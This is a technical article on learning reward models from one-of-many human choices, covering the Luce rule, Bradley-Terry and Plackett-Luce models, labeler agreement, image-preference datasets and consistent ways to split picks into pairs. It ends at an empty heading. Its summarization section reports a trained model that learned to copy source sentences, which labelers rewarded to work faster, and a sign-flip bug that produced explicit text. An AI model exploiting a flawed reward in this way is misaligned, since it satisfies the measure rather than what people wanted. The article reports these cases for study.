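# Learning preferences from one-of-many choices: how a picked option and its rejected alternatives become a training signal

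## What a single choice says, and the model that turns choices into scores

Preference learning is the part of statistics and machine learning that infers what people want from the choices they make. Economists use it to predict how people travel and what they buy. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use it to train their models to give answers people like. The data often consists of one-of-many choices, in which a person sees several options and picks one.

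Suppose a person types a question (the prompt) into a chatbot, gets four answers and picks the second. The record of this choice contains the prompt, the four answers and which one was picked. It doesn't show how the person would have ranked the other three. Four answers can be ranked in 24 ways, six of which put the second answer first, and the pick is equally consistent with all six. The record also doesn't show how strong the preference was. The person may have found the second answer far better than the rest, or may have nearly picked the first.

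The choice set is the options the person saw when making this one choice, here the four answers, and K is the number of options. The picked answer is the winner and the other K − 1 are the losers. A preference model is trained on human choices to take a prompt and an option and return a single number, the score. Options that people are more likely to pick should get higher scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the usual construction, which adds a small layer to a language model to convert its final internal state into one number. Engineers call the preference model a reward model when they use its scores to train another system. That system, usually a language model, is called the policy, and the aim is for it to produce options that people prefer.

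### From scores to probabilities

To learn scores from picks, one needs a rule that connects them. "People pick the option with the highest score" won't do, because the same person can pick differently on two days and two people often disagree on the same day. The standard fix is to add chance. Each option i has a fixed score sᵢ, and at the moment of choice its appeal is

Uᵢ = sᵢ + εᵢ

where εᵢ is random noise, with a fresh draw for every option and every choice. The person picks whichever option has the largest U. Economists call this a random utility model. The economist Daniel McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, traces the idea to L. L. Thurstone, who applied it in 1927 to judgments between two stimuli, with noise from the normal (bell-curve) distribution.

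McFadden points out that two interpretations of the noise are formally equivalent. Either one person's tastes vary from occasion to occasion, or the researcher draws people at random from a population with steady but differing tastes and offers each of them one choice.

Most later work replaces the normal distribution with the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. A standard Gumbel draw falls below a level t with probability exp(−exp(−t)). *An equilibrium approach to modelling social interaction* (2009) attributes this preference essentially to analytical convenience. That is a weak psychological justification, but normal noise is harder to work with. McFadden notes that it gives no convenient formula for more than two options, and in 1976 the computation became impractical beyond four.

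With independent Gumbel noise the formula drops out in a few lines. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, starts by comparing one option's noisy utility with the maximum over the choice set, and the calculation then runs like this:

1. Option j's appeal falls below t with probability exp(−exp(sⱼ) × exp(−t)). This is the Gumbel formula with t − sⱼ in place of t.
2. Because the noise is independent across options, the chance that all of option i's rivals fall below t is the product of their separate chances. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, so the product is exp(−R × exp(−t)), where R is the sum of exp(sⱼ) over the rivals.
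3. Option i's own appeal has density exp(sᵢ) × exp(−t) × exp(−exp(sᵢ) × exp(−t)) at t. Multiplying by the result for the rivals gives the density for "i lands at t and beats everyone", which is exp(sᵢ) × exp(−t) × exp(−W × exp(−t)). Here W is R plus exp(sᵢ), the sum over the whole choice set.
4. Integrating over every possible t, with the substitution u = exp(−t), leaves exp(sᵢ) / W.

Written out in full:

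P(pick i) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

where the sum runs over the choice set. This is the Luce rule, after the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Statisticians know it as multinomial logit and machine-learning researchers as softmax choice. The quantity exp(sᵢ) is the option's strength, and the rule amounts to this: an option's chance of winning is its share of the total strength on offer.

Equivalently, we can imagine that each option has an alarm clock that rings at a random moment, at an average rate equal to the option's strength, and that the option whose clock rings first wins. Each clock's waiting time has exactly the same distribution as exp(−Uᵢ), which is smallest for the option with the highest appeal Uᵢ.

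Could some other noise have produced the same rule? Not if the noise is independent and has the same distribution for every option. McFadden reports a proof that the Gumbel is then both sufficient and necessary. (He calls it "Weibull", a name that now belongs to a different distribution, but the formula in his footnote is the Gumbel.)

### Four options with known strengths

Let the four answers be A, B, C and D, with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 10.

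| Option | Strength | Score (log of strength) | Chance of winning among all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1.386 | 0.4 |
| B | 3 | 1.099 | 0.3 |
| C | 2 | 0.693 | 0.2 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The person in the opening case picked the second answer, B. Under these scores, people pick B 30 percent of the time, although A has a higher score, and they pick an option other than A 60 percent of the time. A single pick is therefore weak evidence about which option has the highest score, and estimating the scores takes many picks. If 1,000 people faced this choice set and about 400, 300, 200 and 100 of them picked A, B, C and D respectively, one could estimate the strengths directly from the counts, up to a common factor.

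Real datasets seldom have 1,000 picks for one choice set, and a prompt may get only one. The method still works because scores can depend on features that options share, so picks from one choice set inform the scores in another. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives a small example with 1,182 anglers who each chose between fishing from the beach, a pier, a boat or a charter boat. The score is a weighted sum of price and catch rate. Fitting means finding the weights that make the observed picks as probable as possible, which were about −0.020 for price and 0.95 for catch rate. By that estimate, raising an option's price by ten units lowers its odds against each alternative by nearly a fifth. A preference model for text computes the score with a neural network instead of a weighted sum, and nobody has to name the features in advance.

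### Two options, and full rankings

When K is 2, the Luce rule becomes the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(i beats j) = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(sᵢ) + exp(sⱼ)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(sᵢ − sⱼ)))

The right-hand form is the logistic function of the difference in scores. A beats B with probability 4/7, or about 0.57, and beats D with probability 0.8. Lambert describes the Bradley-Terry reward model as the most common kind. Lambert also calls the formula a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well, and no one should claim much more for it.

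The Plackett-Luce model extends the Luce rule from a single choice to a ranking of all K options. It treats the ranking as a series of choices in which the person picks a favourite from the full set, then from what remains, and so on until one option is left. Ragain and Ugander (2018) call this repeated selection in *Choosing to Rank*. Each pick follows the Luce rule, and the probability of the ranking is the product of the picks' probabilities. If A, B, C and D have weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, the order A, B, C, D has probability 4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3, or about 0.133. The reverse order has a probability just under 0.01.

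In the clock picture, the ranking is the order in which the clocks ring. The clocks are memoryless, so after one rings, the race among the others starts over and the Luce rule applies again. Sorting the options by noisy appeal therefore gives the same probabilities as repeatedly picking from those that remain. Ragain and Ugander note that the two procedures agree for the Luce rule but yield different rankings for other random utility models.

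Plackett-Luce also shows that a one-of-many choice leaves out the order of the rejected options. The six rankings with B on top have probabilities from 0.014 (B, D, C, A) to 0.114 (B, A, C, D), and they add up to 0.3, the probability that B wins a single choice. Once the scores are known, the model also gives a likely order for the rejected options, but that order comes from the scores, and so from other choices, and the pick of B adds nothing to it directly. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, give both formulas for answers from a language model, one for the top pick and one for the full ranking.

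Some evidence suggests that the rule is more reliable for first places than for the rest of a ranking. Ragain and Ugander compared Plackett-Luce with more flexible models on sushi preferences, elections, car races and search results. The flexible models predicted the top entry about as well as Plackett-Luce did, but predicted later entries much better.

### What the scores do and don't fix

Add the same constant c to every score and each strength grows by the factor exp(c). The factor sits in the numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels:

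exp(sᵢ + c) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ + c) = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 11.386, 11.099, 10.693 and 10 thus predict the same picks as the scores in the table. D's zero is a convention, and only the differences between scores matter. Researchers who want a unique set of scores have to add a condition. Zhu and colleagues, for instance, require the parameters of their scoring function to sum to zero.

The constant can also differ from one prompt to the next without changing any prediction. So an answer that scores 5 under one prompt isn't necessarily better than one that scores 3 under another, since no choice set contained both. *Linear Model and Extensions* notes that anything that varies only between choosers also cancels out of the formula. An angler's income, for example, can't help predict the pick unless it affects the options' scores differently, say by raising the score for boats more than the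 score for piers.

Multiplying the scores does change the probabilities. Doubling them all squares the strengths, to 16, 9, 4 and 1, so A's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.53 and D's falls from 0.1 to 0.03. The options stay in the same order, but people's choices become more predictable. The gap between two scores measures how reliably people pick one option over the other, with the spread of the noise as the unit. It doesn't measure how much they care. The gap will be large if everybody mildly favours one answer, but zero if half the people passionately want that answer and the other half passionately want its rival.

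The last property matters most for everything built on the rule. Divide the Luce probability of A by that of B, and the denominators cancel:

P(pick A) / P(pick B) = exp(sA − sB) = 4/3

The expression no longer contains C or D. The odds of A over B are four to three both in the full set, where their probabilities are 0.4 and 0.3, and when A and B are the only options, where their probabilities are 4/7 and 3/7. The property that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is in the choice set is called independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA.

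Luce took this as the starting point and assumed no noise. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) states the axiom as follows. The probability of picking A from the full set equals the probability that the pick falls in a smaller group containing A, multiplied by the probability of picking A from that group alone. In the example, the pick falls on A or B with probability 0.7, and A wins between those two with probability 4/7, which multiplies to 0.4. The axiom is equivalent to IIA. Luce proved that if every option has some chance of beating every other, the axiom holds exactly when the choice probabilities follow the Luce rule for some set of scores. Anyone who uses the rule therefore assumes IIA, whatever scores they choose, even for near-duplicate options, where McFadden warned in 1976 that it can be inappropriate.

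### Where the rule came from

Luce published the axiom and the formula in 1959. A year later the economists H. D. Block and Jacob Marschak proved that every case of the Luce rule can be derived from some random utility model, though they didn't show what the noise was. A. Marley gave a simpler, constructive argument, which Luce and Patrick Suppes reported in 1965. In the early 1970s McFadden completed the link to Gumbel noise and made the scores depend on measured features of the options, such as the price and catch rate in the fishing example. Economists call that version conditional logit, and McFadden shared the 2000 Nobel prize in economics for work on the theory of such choices. Lambert dates the training of language models on human preferences from 2019, the year of an early experiment at OpenAI.

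## Collecting the choices: what to show, ask and record

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment that used one-of-many choices. GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, wrote four responses to each prompt, and hired labelers picked the best one. In the style tasks, the model continued an excerpt from a book, and labelers looked for either the most "positive and happy" continuation or the most vividly descriptive one. In the summary tasks, it summarised Reddit posts or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The main style models learned from 5,000 choices each, and the main summary models from 60,000.

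Labelers were shown four options because they have to read the prompt before judging any response to it, and more options yield more comparisons per reading. This saves a lot of reading for summaries. A Reddit post could run to 500 tokens (word fragments) and a summary to 75, so a labeler read at most 800 tokens to compare the winner with three losers. Three separate pairs, each with its own post, would take up to 1,950. The style tasks saved less reading because the excerpt had at most 64 tokens.

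Ziegler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 10 in an earlier version of the experiment, since a rating can carry more information than a pick. They dropped ratings because two good labelers would often use the scale differently, and because scores drifted as the model improved and labelers got used to better text. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, a 2026 study of aesthetic judgments, also found that annotators used a five-point scale differently, with one averaging 2.30 and another 3.65. They agreed more closely when they compared pairs.

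### How often two people pick the same option

Ziegler and colleagues sent 5 percent of their choice sets to five different labelers. Two of the authors later labeled a sample of 100 of these sets for each of two tasks, which gives three kinds of agreement to compare:

| Who made the two picks | Positive continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two authors | 62% | 61% |
| An author and a labeler | 44% | 38% |
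| Two labelers | 38% | 46% |
| Random picks | 25% | 25% |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives the agreement between authors and labelers as 38 and 46 percent, but the appendix is probably right because it reports all three comparisons with margins of error.

Under the Luce rule, even two people with identical scores will often pick differently. Their chance of agreeing is the sum of the squared probabilities, which for the answers A, B, C and D in the earlier example is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01, or 30 percent. Even the 60 percent agreement among the people who wrote the instructions requires a clear favourite, for instance an answer that wins 76 percent of the time while the others win 8 percent each. So disagreement alone doesn't show that labelers are careless. The large gap between the labelers' agreement and the instruction writers' on the same sets is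 better evidence of a problem.

### The summarizer that learned to copy

In the style tasks, labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88 percent of the time for positive mood and 86 percent of the time for description. Training on 20,000 choices gave hardly any improvement over training on 5,000.

A model can learn a lot from the options people reject. In one experiment, researchers told labelers never to pick a sexually explicit continuation. When a bug reversed the sign of the reward during a training run, the model learned to write only explicit text.

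In summarization, the trained model mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71 percent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 percent on news articles. Labelers still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96 percent of the Reddit posts and 84 percent of the news articles. A baseline that copied the first three sentences of the source beat the model in 55 percent of the Reddit comparisons and 60 percent of the news ones.

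Accuracy may partly explain why labelers preferred copied summaries. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and didn't mention copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When OpenAI's researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained on human-written summaries. But accuracy can't fully explain the preference, because labelers also preferred copied text to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main point. In *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), a post about the experiment, the researchers said that labelers wanted to work fast and could quickly check whether a summary was copied and select it if it was.

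The agreement figures fit that account. On Reddit summaries, the labelers agreed with each other 46 percent of the time and with the authors 38 percent, as expected if the labelers shared a rule that the authors didn't. On positive continuations, the labelers agreed more with the authors than with each other. The margins of error are wide (5 points on the figures involving authors), so this is only a hint, but it suggests a weakness in the usual quality checks. Scale AI, the company that supplied the labelers, dropped freelancers who did badly on sets where several trusted labelers had agreed. That check can't catch a shortcut that the trusted labelers also take, and neither can the win rates, because they came from the same pool of labelers.

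In their 2020 follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues switched to showing labelers two summaries at a time and collecting the comparisons in large batches, which left time to check them. In 2019 the labels had to come back within about half an hour because the model was training on them. The researchers also trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and had them write down their interpretation of each summary before seeing the post. Labelers now agreed with researchers 77 percent of the time, and researchers agreed with each other 73 percent of the time.

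These numbers aren't directly comparable with those from 2019, because two random picks agree half the time with pairs but only a quarter of the time with sets of four. Subtracting the chance rate from the agreement, then dividing by one minus the chance rate, puts both on a scale where chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1. On this scale, agreement between researchers on Reddit summaries changed little, from 0.48 to 0.46, while agreement between researchers and labelers rose from 0.17 to 0.54. Showing fewer options therefore didn't create the improvement just by raising the chance rate, although the later figures leave out comparisons where somebody was indifferent. The improvement also doesn't show that pairs are better than sets of four, since the team changed several things at once, and closer contact with the labelers seems at least as likely a cause.

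### Picks from a chat server

The other way to get choices is to find people already making them. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the history of a channel on the chat platform Discord, where users typed prompts to a bot running the image generator Stable Diffusion. The bot replied with several images, and a user could send one back with the prompt to get refined versions. The messages followed a fixed format, so a simple program could extract each prompt, its images and the user's pick.

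About seven weeks of chat, from December 2022 to January 2023, yielded 25,205 choices by 2,659 users over 98,807 images. Of the choice sets, 23,722 had four images, 953 had three and 530 had two. Wu and colleagues used most of the choices to train a preference model, from which they derived the Human Preference Score. They started from CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. They held back 5,000 choices and measured how often different predictors guessed the user's pick:

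| Predictor | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 26.1% |
| Aesthetic model that ignores the prompt | 31.4% |
| CLIP before training on the choices | 32.9% |
| Human | 42.0% |
| CLIP after training on the choices | 43.5% |

The human score of 42 percent measures how well one person guesses another's choice, not how well people judge images, because the "right" answer is whatever one particular user picked. Some of the shortfall is unavoidable. In the example with A, B, C and D, even somebody who knew all the scores exactly would guess A every time and be right in 40 percent of cases.

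Missing context accounts for more of it. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, found a similar pattern on pairs of images, where human annotators scored 68.0 percent, their trained model 70.5 and random guessing 56.8. They point out that the user's prompt may have captured only part of the idea the user had in mind, while the annotators saw only the prompt. They called their model's performance superhuman, but by their own account it beat people who didn't know what the user wanted. The trained model's lead in the Discord data is also small, at 1.5 points, given that the standard error on each score is about 0.7 points with 5,000 choices.

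Another problem with treating these picks as judgments of quality is that users were choosing which image the bot should work on next, not which was best. A user might pick a flawed image with a promising composition over a finished one that needed no more work. The log also contains no choice for a prompt if the user disliked all the images and gave up. Wu and colleagues warn that the picks reflect the taste of people active on one server, many of them experienced users who had tuned their prompts to suit Stable Diffusion.

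Hired labelers and logged users thus have different weaknesses. The labelers answered the researchers' question, but they had no stake in the answer and looked for ways to save time. The Discord users, who did care about the result, had a different question in mind when they chose.

### The move to pairs and rankings

Other image datasets from 2023 dropped the single pick. Kirstain and colleagues tried three formats while building their web app: four images without ties, two images without ties, and two images with a button for a tie. The last did best on user engagement and agreement between raters. This is the most direct evidence against one-of-four choices, but they didn't try four images with a way to decline, and raw agreement favours pairs for the reason given above.

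For *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images per prompt. They got 136,892 pairs from only 8,878 prompts, and two annotators agreed on 65.3 percent of pairs. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the successor to the Discord dataset, also switched to rankings. Its hired annotators ranked 107,515 groups of four images for training. Ranking four images compares all six pairs, while picking one compares only the three pairs that include the winner.

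Most recent datasets follow one of these two patterns. *CropReward* (2026) asks people to compare two crops of a photograph, and *TASTE* (2026) has five raters rank four graphic designs. *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces* (2026) has four screen designs per prompt, which would suit a one-of-four choice, but shows them as six separate pairs. Each of its 20 participants judged all 600 pairs.

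One-of-many choices are still collected mainly where a product already shows several options. The image service Midjourney returns a grid of four, and Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, included 331,955 Midjourney images with the users' picks in their dataset, or roughly 83,000 choices if every grid was complete. They converted the picks into pairs, each judged only by the one user's pick, while 9 to 19 annotators judged each pair in the rest of the dataset. For text, Meta's Community Alignment dataset (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*) also uses sets of four responses.

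The PRISM dataset falls in between. Its participants rated responses from up to four language models on a sliding scale, then continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. The ratings therefore include a one-of-many choice with a real consequence for the participant.

### What to record

The record should include the rejected options as well as the chosen one, because the meaning of a choice depends on the alternatives. With the strengths used earlier, people pick B 30 percent of the time from the full set but 75 percent of the time when D is the only alternative. The record should also keep each choice set together. If someone splits a set into pairs and discards the grouping, nobody can tell that three comparisons came from a single decision.

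The record should include the order in which options were shown, because people may favour an option for where it appears. This problem is severe in logs of ordinary use. If the best option always comes first, no analysis can separate the effect of its quality from that of its position. Ziegler and colleagues shuffled the order when they compared finished models. Shuffling stops position from favouring any one option on average, and recording the order lets researchers measure the size of the effect.

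Recording an anonymous identifier for each chooser takes almost no effort and makes several later analyses possible. Researchers can separate McFadden's two interpretations of the noise, changing moods and lasting differences between people, only if they know which choices came from the same person. Kirstain and colleagues kept user identifiers in 2023, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used them to fit separate preference models for the 631 most active users, holding back 50 pairs from each for testing. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) also links every rating to a survey of the participant's background and stated preferences.

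Identifiers also help with quality control if several labelers answer some of the same questions. Stiennon and colleagues drew 10 to 20 percent of each labeler's questions from a shared pool. For questions with enough answers, taking the most common answer of three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72 to 77 percent. To check whether labelers' standards were drifting, they also included comparisons between a baseline model's summary and a human-written one in most batches. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers didn't improve the reward model, and labels given with low confidence were still better than no labels.

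A labeler who must pick between two equally good options will pick at random. That does little harm if many labelers see the same set, because the picks will split evenly and the scores will come out close. If only one labeler sees it, the pick looks like a real preference. A tie button avoids this, but some labelers use it much more than others. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, the share of ties ranged from zero to 25.7 percent across labelers, and those who declared more ties agreed less with the consensus. Some of them were probably using the button to avoid hard decisions.

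With more than two options, "tie" is also ambiguous, since it could mean that all the options are equal or that only the top two are. *EditScore* (2025) deals with this by letting annotators sort five images into tiers, which record which images tied and at what rank.

A tie is different from "none of these", so the two need separate buttons. *TECCI* (2026), a dataset of edited images, has a single button for "Equally Good/Bad", so two excellent edits and two useless ones can leave the same record. Usage logs can be ambiguous in a similar way. According to *Human Learning by Model Feedback* (2023), Midjourney users ask for a larger version of an image if they are satisfied with one of the four. A user who doesn't ask may have disliked all four, or may have left for an unrelated reason.

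An explicit "none of these" option removes bad data and also gives the scores a common zero point across prompts, which ordinary choices can't provide. Suppose one prompt has answers with strengths 4, 3, 2 and 1, and another has answers with strengths 40, 30, 20 and 10. The picks will split in the same proportions for both. If we add "none of these" as a fifth option with strength 10, people will choose it half the time for the first prompt and about 9 percent of the time for the second. *CropReward* does something similar within each photograph by setting the score of the uncropped original to zero, so a positive score means people would usually prefer the crop to the original. "None of these" works this way across prompts only if people apply the same standard of "good enough" to each of them, and somebody who wants a quick joke may be easier to satisfy than somebody who wants medical advice.

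## Turning one choice into pairs, and why the pairs are lopsided

When somebody picks B from the answers A, B, C and D, the pick implies three comparisons: B over A, B over C and B over D. Many training methods take their data as pairs of a chosen and a rejected answer. Lambert notes that developers usually reduce even graded judgments to such pairs. Pair-splitting means replacing one choice with separate comparisons between the winner and losing answers. Statisticians call it rank-breaking because they mostly do it to rankings.

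Choosing one of K options gives K − 1 pairs. The chosen option is the preferred one in every pair, and no pair compares two rejected options. A pick from nine options therefore supplies only 8 of the 36 comparisons that a full ranking would give.

We can also compare the formats in bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. A comparison of two answers carries at most 1 bit, a pick from four at most 2, and a ranking of four at most 4.58 (the base-2 logarithm of the 24 possible orders). These maximums apply when all outcomes are equally likely. If the four answers have strengths of 4, 3, 2 and 1, a pick carries 1.85 bits. Splitting a pick from four produces three comparisons. Three separate decisions could carry up to 3 bits, but these comparisons all come from one decision, so together they carry at most 2.

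The pairs are also lopsided across the dataset, because two options are compared only when one of them is picked. In the earlier example with 1,000 people, A, B, C and D got about 400, 300, 200 and 100 picks, so splitting yields 700 comparisons of A with B but only 300 of C with D. The scores of weak options are therefore less certain. Khetan and Oh found this in a simulation where 16,000 people each ranked their top 16 out of 128 items (*Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation*, 2016). The errors in the estimated scores were much larger for weak items than for strong ones. When the known positions were spread over the whole ranking, the errors were about the same for all items.

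### Why comparing the winner with every loser works

Each of the 400 people who pick A adds one record of A over B, and each of the 300 who pick B adds one record of B over A. Those who pick C or D add nothing to this pair. The ratio of A-over-B records to B-over-A records is therefore 4:3, the same as the ratio of A's strength to B's.

The usual way to fit the scores is to minimise the pairwise logistic loss, which for each record is minus the log of the probability that the Bradley-Terry model gives to the recorded result. For any pair, the loss is lowest when the predicted share of wins equals the recorded share. Under the true scores, A should beat B 4/7 of the time, and A won 400 of the 700 comparisons, which is also 4/7. The predicted and recorded shares match for the other five pairs too, so the true scores minimise the loss for all six pairs at once. No other scores do as well, except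 those that add the same constant to every true score.

The argument requires IIA but doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Under IIA, the odds between two options stay the same whatever else is in the choice set, so pairs from different choice sets can go into the same dataset.

Real counts will differ from 400 and 300 by chance, but the differences matter less as data accumulates. A fitting method is called consistent if its estimates approach the true scores as the data grows without limit, provided its model of how choices are made is right. Comparing the winner with every loser is consistent under the Luce rule.

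With enough choices per option, one can estimate preferences by counting wins, without minimizing a training loss. *Stop Relying on No-Choice and Don't Repeat the Moves* (Saha and Gaillard, 2024) uses this approach in an algorithm that decides which products to offer. After each customer's choice, the algorithm records a win for the chosen product over everything else on display and over "no choice", which is always available. Dividing a product's wins over "no choice" by its losses to "no choice" gives an estimate of its strength relative to "no choice". If "no choice" has strength 10 and A has strength 4, A will collect about four wins for every ten losses against "no choice", whatever else is on display. The algorithm uses an optimistic version of this estimate so that it keeps trying products with few recorded comparisons.

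### Which splits are consistent

*Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation* (Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues, 2013) examined ways to split full rankings into pairs. Under the Plackett-Luce model, using all the pairs is consistent, but using only neighbours (first against second, second against third and so on) is not, unless all the options are equally strong. *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking* (Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia, 2014) then gave the complete rule for this model. A split is consistent exactly when it consists of whole stars, meaning that if it compares the option at some rank with anything below it, it compares that option with everything below it.

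Khetan and Oh state the theorem in a form that also covers incomplete rankings. They look for options that separate the rest cleanly into those ranked above and those ranked below. There may be nothing above such an option, but there must be something below it. Each of these separators is the centre of a star that connects it to everything below. Then:

- Comparisons that lie outside these stars make the estimate inconsistent in general.
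- Comparisons inside the stars give a consistent estimate, provided that all the comparisons in one star have the same weight. Different stars can have different weights.

In a one-of-many choice, the only separator is the winner, which ranks above the other K − 1 options. The safe split therefore pairs the winner with every rejected option and gives all K − 1 pairs equal weight.

Unequal weights can easily distort the comparison between two options. Suppose a developer wants the model to concentrate on close comparisons, and doubles the weight of the winner's pair with the strongest loser. When C wins, the strongest loser is A, so C's 200 wins over A count as 400. When A wins, the strongest loser is B, so A's 400 wins over C still count as 400. The weighted counts for A and C are equal, although A is twice as strong as C.

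The ban on other comparisons is more surprising, because it excludes some that are certainly true. Suppose people pick their two favourites without saying which is better. If they pick A and B, then each of those beat both C and D. But there is no separator here, and counting these comparisons gives the wrong ratios. With the usual strengths, A will be recorded as beating C about 2.3 times as often as C beats A, when the true ratio is 2. A product that lets users select several options therefore needs a different method.

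The theorem also depends on the Gumbel noise behind the Luce rule. Azari Soufiani and colleagues proved in 2014 that with normal noise, the only consistent way to split a ranking into pairs is to use every pair, so comparing only the winner with the losers is inconsistent. Because normal noise has thinner tails, a small advantage counts for more against several rivals than against one. For four nearly equal options, splitting the picks into pairs and fitting them with the correct normal formula would overstate every gap by about 22 percent, though the order would still be right. More data won't remove this error, but it is tolerable for many purposes.

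### Splits that fail

Developers may want only the strongest loser, because telling it apart from the winner takes the finest judgment, or only the weakest, because that comparison is the least doubtful. Either choice requires initial scores, perhaps from an earlier model. The table shows what happens to the 1,000 picks if those scores rank the options correctly.

| Pair | True ratio | Every loser | Only the highest-scoring loser | Only the lowest-scoring loser | One random loser (average) |
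|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4:3 | 400:300 | 400:300 | none | 133:100 |
| A and C | 4:2 | 400:200 | 0:200 | none | 133:67 |
| A and D | 4:1 | 400:100 | 0:100 | 400:0 | 133:33 |
| B and C | 3:2 | 300:200 | none | none | 100:67 |
| B and D | 3:1 | 300:100 | none | 300:0 | 100:33 |
| C and D | 2:1 | 200:100 | none | 200:100 | 67:33 |

Keeping only the highest-scoring loser from each choice ranks the two weakest answers, C and D, above the two strongest, A and B. Whenever C wins, the strongest loser is A, which gives 200 records of C over A. Whenever A wins, the strongest loser is B, so there is no record of A over C. The loss keeps falling as C's fitted score rises, so the score rises without limit. The same happens to D. A neural network that shares parameters across many answers won't reach infinite scores, but training will push it in that direction.

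Keeping only the lowest-scoring loser does less harm. The gap between C's and D's scores comes out right, and A and B both score higher than either. But A and B never lose to D in these records and are never compared with each other, so both scores rise without limit and nothing determines their order. A model trained this way can learn to avoid bad answers, but it gets no direct evidence about which of two good answers is better.

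In both cases, whether a comparison stays in the dataset depends on which option won. If only the strongest loser is kept, the comparison between A and C stays when C wins but not when A wins. If only the weakest loser is kept, the comparison between A and D stays only when A wins.

Rankings can cause the same problem, even though the person chooses the runner-up. Suppose someone keeps only the comparison of first place with second place. Under the Plackett-Luce model, "A first, B second" has probability 4/10 × 3/6, and "B first, A second" has probability 3/10 × 4/7. Their ratio is 7:6, but it should be 4:3. For A and D, the ratio is 3:2, but it should be 4:1. D rarely finishes in the top two, but when it does, there is a fair chance that it finished first, so keeping only these comparisons makes D look much better than it is.

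Another shortcut avoids pairs and trains a yes/no classifier to predict whether people picked an option. The classifier's score is the log-odds of a pick. People pick A 40 percent of the time, so its score is log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41. They pick D 10 percent of the time, so its score is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20. The classifier therefore scores A 1.79 higher than D, although the true gap is log 4, or 1.39. If A and D were the only options, the classifier would score A 2.77 higher, which is twice the true gap.

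The classifier orders the options correctly within this choice set, but not necessarily across several. Suppose A appears only alongside three answers of strength 12 each. The total strength is 40, so people pick A 10 percent of the time, and the classifier gives it the same score that D gets in the original set, even though A is the better answer. The pairwise loss avoids this problem because it only compares options that a person saw together.

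### One random loser, and what the others add

Keeping one loser at random gives consistent estimates. Each loser has the same chance of selection whichever option wins, so all the ratios are preserved, as the last column of the table shows. The estimates are noisier, however, because they use fewer comparisons. If the options are about equally strong, the variance of the estimated scores is 2(K − 1)/K times what it would be with all the losers kept. For sets of four this factor is 1.5, so discarding two thirds of the comparisons loses about one third of the information, and 1,500 choices with one loser each give about as much information as 1,000 choices with three.

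Selecting pairwise comparisons at random can make an estimator inconsistent for some kinds of data. Khetan and Oh simulated incomplete rankings of 128 items with eight known separators, and an estimator given randomly selected comparisons was inconsistent, presumably because such rankings imply many comparisons that lie outside the stars. With little data, though, an inconsistent estimator can still have a smaller error than a consistent one, since its estimates may vary less.

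The extra losers add so little because their comparisons are correlated. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three equally strong options. Each option beats any single rival half the time. If its two comparisons were independent, it would beat both rivals a quarter of the time, but it actually does so a third of the time. An option that beats one rival has probably drawn favorable noise, which also helps it against the other.

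If the comparisons were independent, B would beat all its rivals with probability 3/7 × 3/5 × 3/4, or 0.19, whereas the Luce rule gives 0.3. The same calculation for each of the four answers gives probabilities that add up to 0.60. Treating the comparisons as independent therefore implicitly gives a 40 percent probability to outcomes in which no answer beats all the others, which a pick can never produce. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a paper on training robots from rankings, makes the similar point that splitting into pairs keeps the data but loses the joint structure.

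The method still finds the right scores even though it wrongly treats the pairs as independent. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, explain why for rankings split into all their pairs, including rankings of different lengths. Fitting the pairs amounts to finding scores for which each option's predicted average rank equals its observed average rank. Correlation between the comparisons doesn't change the expected value of that average, so it doesn't bias the scores.

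Splitting choices into pairs makes the error bars too small if a standard formula treats the pairs as independent. With sets of four, 1,000 decisions produce 3,000 pairs, which the formula counts as 3,000 separate pieces of evidence. If the options are about equally strong, the true variance for sets of K options is K/2 times what the formula gives, which is twice as large for sets of four and 4.5 times as large for sets of nine. Correct error bars require treating each choice as the unit of data, which is another reason to keep each choice set together in the record.

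### What happened when OpenAI shuffled the pairs

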